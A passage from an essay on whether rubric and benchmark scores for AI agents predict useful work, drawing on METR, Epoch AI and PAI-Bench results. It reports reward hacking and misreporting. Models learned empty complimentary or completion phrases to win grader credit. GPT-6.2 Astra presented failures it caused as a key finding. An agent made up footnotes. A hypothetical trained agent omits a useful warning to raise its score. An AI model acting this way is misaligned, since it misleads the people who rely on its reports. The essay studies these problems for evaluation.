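| Persistence | How similar the agent's descriptions of itself and its goals are from one session to the next |
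| Recovery | How far the agent returns to its original state after someone has misled and then corrected it |

The recovery score after k corrections is

R = max(0, 1 − distance from the original after k corrections / distance before any correction)

If a misleading prompt moves the agent's self-description a distance of 0.4 from the original and two corrections bring it back to 0.1, the score is 0.75.

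The persistence score is harder to interpret because it can rank an agent that changes more as more persistent. It divides each change between consecutive sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. If an agent's self-description drifts steadily in one direction over 11 sessions, each change is a tenth of the total drift, so the agent scores 0.9. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions scores close to 0, because each tiny change equals the largest difference.

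Perrier and Bennett tried the metrics in five small experiments with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The identifiability score was zero in all five, yet the agent still planned well in some of them. In another experiment, agents with and without a memory retrieval system both had perfect persistence scores, but the one without retrieval made better plans. They conclude that identity and planning are not related in a straightforward way. The metrics cover only single agents, so they do not measure whether a team keeps its shared goals.

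#### Recalling a rule and acting on it

The two researchers' later paper offers one explanation for such results. An agent may be able to recall each of its rules when asked, without ever having all of them in its input when it acts. If two rules are both present at a single step, then each is present at some step, but the reverse does not hold, because the two rules may be present at different steps.

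Suppose the invoice agent has the rule "never edit the ledger" in its input while it reads the first 100 files. The harness then drops the oldest messages, including the rule, to save space, and the agent retrieves its instructions for correcting totals. It has had both pieces of information during the run, but only the second is present when it opens the ledger. A quiz about its rules would not reveal this problem. Perrier and Bennett therefore propose one score for whether both pieces appeared at some point during the run and another for whether they were present at the same time. A tester can calculate both from a log of the agent's inputs. The stricter second score still shows only that the rule was available, not that the model followed it.

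#### The persistent-identity benchmark

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents PAI-Bench, a September 2026 test of whether agents stay faithful to an identity the tester has installed. Zhao and Zhao invented 16 profiles, each with a name, a predecessor called its "parent", a mission, values, and rules about who may change the profile. They installed each profile in three agents, each based on a different GPT-5.6 model, and gave every agent 32 prompts, for 1,536 responses. Each prompt began a new conversation, but the stored profile remained available.

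All 48 responses gave the parent's name when the researchers asked for it directly. When the researchers instead asked the agents to introduce themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, only one of 48 introductions named the parent and 14 included the agent's own name. In a follow-up with eight profiles, the researchers explicitly asked for the agent's name, its parent and how it addresses its collaborator. The number of introductions containing all three rose from zero to seven.

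The agents evidently still had the information but left it out when the prompt did not clearly ask for it. A person asked to introduce themselves might also leave out an ancestor's name. Zhao and Zhao accept that the low figure may reflect the agents' judgment of relevance.

The overall scores also depended heavily on the grader. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 graded the same responses to half of the profiles, they gave identical marks in 48% of cases, and the average score Claude gave was 12.5 points lower. No human ratings show which grader was more accurate.

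PAI-Bench has little bearing on whether an agent can do a job, because its only check of ability is a fixed arithmetic question that does not count towards the main score. Zhao and Zhao compared separately installed agents rather than following one agent as it moved to a new model.

Most of these measures would therefore not help the controller, who has no reason to care whether the agent can name its predecessor. Remembering the new price and obeying the rule about the ledger matter, but the invoice rubric already tests both by checking what the agent does. A better way to test identity itself would be to remove the agent's name and invented character from its instructions, keep its task information and rules, and check whether its rubric scores change.

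### Rules for rubrics

Graders should judge only evidence from the run. A former employer can vouch for an accountant, but an agent's good work last month may have come from a different configuration. An agent's statement that it "always checks for duplicates" is no evidence that it checked this time. Where possible, the tester should also hide the model's name from the grader so its reputation cannot influence the marks.

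The tester should save a copy of the agent's memory at the start of each run. If that memory already contains the $54,000 total, the criterion for the right total no longer tests whether the agent can reconcile the invoices. The same applies to lessons from earlier attempts at the task. They may be a legitimate part of a test where memory carries over between runs, but readers need to know that the agent had them.

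Handovers need their own criteria whenever one agent or session continues another's work. For the team with the invoices, a criterion could be: "The email reader's note gives the new price of $35 and its start date of 1 May." Testers can also stop runs halfway and give fresh copies of the agent only the files and the handover notes. If these copies succeed much less often than uninterrupted agents, the notes probably leave out something important.

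The published score should credit the whole configuration, including any critic, fallback model or human help. "Fable 5.1 scored 22.9%" is misleading without the fallback models that took part in three quarters of the tasks. A score should also come with conditions under which it expires. For the invoice agent, the record might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Change that requires a retest |
|---|---|---|
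| Model | Dated version, high effort | A new version, effort level or safety filter |
| Harness | Release number and list of tools | A release that changes the tools, instructions or memory |
| Other models | No critic, no fallback | The addition of either |
| Instructions | Saved copy | A change of wording |
| Starting memory | Empty | Notes from earlier invoices |
| Budget | 500 turns and $5 per task | A lower limit |

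How much to retest can depend on what changed and how much harm a mistake could do. If the harness gains a calendar tool, rerunning twenty invoice tasks may be enough to check that nothing broke. A new model version requires rerunning the full set. The tester can mark the old score as provisional until those runs are complete. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the score is only a record of what that version did.

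## Whether rubric scores predict useful work

Suppose the invoice agent scores 80% on 100 reconciliation tasks, and its configuration hasn't changed since. The controller still has to decide whether to let it handle the company's real invoices. The score helps only if memos that do well on the rubric are also ones a controller can use.

### A validity argument in four steps

Measurement specialists treat this as a question of *validity*, or how well the evidence supports what people conclude from a score. Validity depends on the conclusion as well as the test. An 80% score can be good evidence that one agent is better than another but poor evidence that either can work unsupervised. Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, advised people who use tests to write out their reasoning from the performance to the decision and to look for evidence for each step.

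| Step | Claim about the invoice agent | Evidence needed | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Its memos earned 80% of the available points | Trial runs of the rubric; comparison of the grader with experts | Faulty criteria or a lenient grader |
| Generalisation | It would score about 80% on other tasks of this kind | Many varied tasks and repeated runs | Too few tasks, or tasks that leaked |
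| Extrapolation | Its memos on the company's real invoices would be about as good | Independent judgments of real work | Qualities that the rubric leaves out |
| Decision | The company should use it, with an accountant checking each memo | The cost of mistakes, of checking and of the alternatives | An average score used in place of the rate of costly mistakes |

One weak step undermines the argument, however strong the others are. Outsiders often cannot check the scoring. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's reviewers looked at eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Generalisation can fail on a test that once worked well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended a replacement for the best-known coding test because that test's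 tasks had increasingly leaked into training data.

Extrapolation gets the least attention, because checking it takes a second judgment of the work that does not rely on the rubric.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software is a good field for checking whether scores extrapolate to useful work, because it has automatic scores and a real standard of acceptance. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the version that everyone uses. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified checks only whether the changed code passes a set of tests.

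METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

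Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests had missed. METR estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job.

Four changes are too few to establish a rate. Even if none of the four is acceptable, the true share of acceptable changes could be as high as 49% by the Wilson method. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR's staff were not the maintainers.

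METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with several of these problems. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long before. Nobody told them which changes came from a model.

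The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect taste or chance. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. METR's counts and average gaps imply roughly these figures for the five models together:

| Measure | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| The change passed the automatic tests | 56% |
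| A maintainer would merge it | 21% |
| A maintainer would merge it, after the correction | Just over 30% |

After the correction, the gap is about 24 points, and maintainers would still turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the agents' corrected figures are too high. The figures could also be too low, because maintainers might have accepted some old human changes because they recognised them.

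The maintainers objected to more than details. METR repeated the analysis with an easier standard, accepting any change the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to acceptable, and the models' scores were again about half of their test scores. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the code, and some did not fix the reported problem. The tests rarely rejected valid changes. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

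A model's test score is also a weak predictor of the quality of its code. GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but the maintainers found far more problems with the quality of GPT-5's code.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style, and newer models may do better. METR also found that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. That finding is shaky because the difference is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

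An automatic test suite is like a rubric that covers only whether the code works. If someone asked the maintainers about their other complaints, those could become criteria too, and a rubric that included them would probably better predict whether they accept the code.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho argues that this problem affects most benchmarks. Their designers want to run them quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with a definite end. The scores then track progress on work that is easy to grade. Ho's example is GDPval, the test of office work. Models soon matched professionals on it, while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. But companies take time to adopt new tools, so a small economic effect does not by itself show that the test was misleading.

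Ho proposes giving AI systems work that people have done and asking whether those people would use the result. He tried this on three tasks from his own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho would still rather have rewritten it from scratch.
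- ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text of an article into a publishing system but made up the footnotes.

Epoch AI later turned this into a larger test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models on the share of rubric items they met, with the same items Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

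Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric items does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, because those items may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of their runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An agent could earn marks for writing up such an experiment clearly, even though the main conclusion was wrong.

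In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newly released ones. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's lower standard for contractors on a data centre analysis, so whether an agent passes depends partly on whose work it has to match.

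The 17-point gap is evidence that the index misses something that matters in this kind of work. If the index captured everything relevant, two models with equal ratings should do about equally well at Epoch, apart from chance.

The finding that no model met the standard needs more careful interpretation, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has learned to do. It removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the tasks that remain. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do would have to include the charting task too.

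### The objection that small tests are subjective

Ho accepts that his approach gives up some rigour. He chose the tasks, set the standard and judged the results himself, and another editor might have kept the article Ho wanted to rewrite. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because its standard is what one office finds acceptable.

METR found that experienced maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once merged, so one person's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence. Small tests also have large margins of error. Suppose the gap between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 11 tasks, the 95% margin on the average gap is about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 points could be due to chance. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the margin would be about 13 points, and the 17-point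 gap would exceed it.

These objections don't make a large automatic benchmark a better guide to real work. With 500 tasks, its random error is small, but its scores may still be off by 24 points for reasons that adding tasks would not fix. The two kinds of test work best together. A tester can run the automatic test on everything, have experts judge a sample by hand, and use their judgments to work out what a given automatic score means for real work.

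Small tests can also use METR's safeguards. Judges should not know who did the work, and they should grade some human work in the same way to show how often they reject work that was good enough in practice. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index already has some of these strengths on a larger scale.

### Training against a rubric

A rubric that predicts useful work when it is first published can stop predicting it once developers train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever behaviour raised the score more likely, whether or not it improved the work.

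Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent on the six criteria from earlier. The agent learns to state one total, explain the price change and the duplicate, name two records and stay on one page. In one folder, 40 of the delivery notes have no signature. A good accountant would mention this, because the company may not have received those pallets. The warning earns no points and takes up space on the page, so training may teach the agent to leave it out, raising its score while making the memo less useful to the controller.

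METR suspected something similar in its coding study. If developers train models mostly on tasks that a program can check, the models should be better at passing tests than at writing documentation. The pattern of faults fits that explanation, but METR did not compare models trained in different ways, so the pattern could have other causes.

In 2025, researchers began to use rubric scores directly as training rewards, and models improved on open-ended questions, including medical ones. Some models also learned to open by complimenting the user's question or to close by declaring the answer complete. Graders gave credit for these phrases although they added nothing, so the researchers had to add penalties for them.

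Training towards a rubric can also improve qualities that the rubric doesn't measure, as the ClawTrack training experiment showed.

The 2026 results are harder to interpret because developers seldom publish what they trained on. For example, the model that met the most criteria on Harvey's legal test also had a high hallucination rate, which could have several causes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This would explain why Astra does better on the index than at Epoch, but it is one writer's impression. A model could also do worse at Epoch because it lacks experience with that kind of work.

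#### Tuning without training

A developer can overfit a rubric without training a model. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good versions of the invoice agent's instructions, and each score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 7.5 points above its true level, because the company picked it for a score that was partly luck. The advantage disappears when the company tests that version on new tasks.

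### Hidden criteria, fresh tasks and expert review

One way to detect overfitting is to keep part of the rubric hidden. The tester writes twelve criteria, gives the developer six for training, and compares the gains on both halves. These results are invented:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six criteria used in training | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| Six hidden criteria | 65% | 71% | 6 points |

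Here only a fifth of the improvement carried over. If both halves had risen by 30 points, the agent would probably have learned to write better memos.

Hidden criteria only help if they cover different qualities from the visible ones. METR's coding agent never saw its tests, and its code still fell short because the tests covered function but not documentation or style. Hidden criteria also protect less with repeated use. A developer who compares twenty versions on them and keeps the best has started tuning to those criteria, even without reading them.

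New tasks protect against memorised answers and lucky selection. But if they are scored with the old rubric, an agent that has learned what the grader rewards will do just as well on them, and the rubric will still give no marks for the unsigned delivery notes.

Expert review is the only one of these checks that can find a quality nobody thought to list. Every few months, two or three controllers could read a sample of memos without seeing the rubric, say which they would act on, and explain why. If rubric scores have risen by 20 points since the last review but the controllers accept no more memos than before, higher scores no longer indicate more useful memos. The controllers' reasons, such as "It should have told me about the unsigned notes," can also become new criteria straight away.

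The reviewers should be people who use the work, because someone who has graded with the rubric for months may overlook flaws it doesn't cover.

### Decisions that a score can support

#### Choosing between agents

Choosing between two agents requires less of a rubric score than the other decisions do, because the agents only have to rank in the same order on the buyer's own work.

Rubric scores don't always predict useful work. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, and IBTimes UK reports that Astra passed more than twice as many legal tasks as Fable on Harvey's test. At Epoch, Fable was 17 points ahead. Kan and colleagues put Astra first overall on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering. These results are compatible because the tests contain different work, so a law firm and a research group could sensibly buy different models.

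Buyers should therefore give the leading candidates twenty or thirty of their own tasks and have the people who will use the results judge them. They should also compare the full cost, including the time spent correcting the work. OpenAI puts Astra's cost per task on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of Fable 5.2's, with Fable running at its maximum setting. That saving can disappear if the cheaper work needs more correction. Suppose one agent costs $20 per memo and its memos need ten minutes of corrections, while another costs $1 and its memos need forty. With an accountant at $60 an hour, the totals are $30 and $41 per memo.

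#### Setting the level of supervision

A company deciding how closely to supervise an agent needs to know how often the agent's work contains a serious mistake. An average rubric score doesn't measure this. An agent that writes memos can average 80% because every memo has a small fault, or because one memo in five is worthless and the rest are perfect.

Suppose a wrong memo costs the company $6,000 on average. An accountant's check costs $60 and catches 80% of wrong memos. If p is the share of memos that are wrong, checking every memo pays when

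p × 0.8 × $6,000 > $60

which means when p is above 1.25%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is below that, a tester would need about 240 tasks without a single wrong memo. Few of the tests described so far have that many tasks, let alone that many in one line of work. A rubric score can therefore justify adding supervision much more easily than it can justify removing it.

A company also needs to test what share of mistakes a reviewer catches, because mistakes are harder to spot in polished work. It can do this by adding memos with known errors to the ones the accountant reviews.

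Work that always needs correction may still save time. METR reviewed 15 coding changes made by an agent, found none acceptable, and estimated that repairing each would take 42 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours to do the whole task. That would save almost half the time. But the tasks came from METR's experiment with experienced open-source developers, which found that using AI slowed them down. Reading the agent's work and explaining what is wrong with it also take time, so a company should time the whole process, not just the repair.

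METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

#### Forecasting automation

A forecast that AI will take over a job needs the most support, because the tested tasks have to represent the job, the trend has to continue, and employers have to be willing to use the results.

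Tests usually cover only a small part of a job. *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) started from 2,058 core tasks in management, business, finance and computing occupations. It found only 149 of them, or 7%, suitable for practical exams that a model could take using only text and no tools. A model wrote the exams, the answer keys and the marking programs. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5% on the exams, and those released in 2025 averaged 66%.

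At that pace, the average would reach about 92% after one more year and pass 100% the year after, so the growth cannot stay linear for long. More importantly, progress on 7% of the tasks is weak evidence about the other 93%, which need images, software or other people. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say the exams still need considerable validation. Because a model wrote both the questions and the answers, the exams may also reflect how that model describes the job.

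In February, Ho gave even odds that AI would rebuild the website on its first try by late 2027, publish the article by mid-2028 and write one by around the end of 2028. The first date may be too late, because he based it partly on expecting AI to handle software tasks about a day long by the end of 2026, and METR's November figure of up to 27 hours already exceeds that.

Even if all three dates are right, Ho doesn't expect to lose his job by then, because he would spend his time on whatever AI still did badly. For example, if AI prepared better questions for podcast interviews, the hard part would be understanding them well enough to ask good follow-ups during the conversation, which a rubric for written questions wouldn't measure.

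Forecasters can get firmer evidence from what employers do with tasks that agents already pass. For example, Epoch now partly automates its basic charts. Measuring how much work this saves would require recording how often employees still correct the charts and what they do with the time saved.
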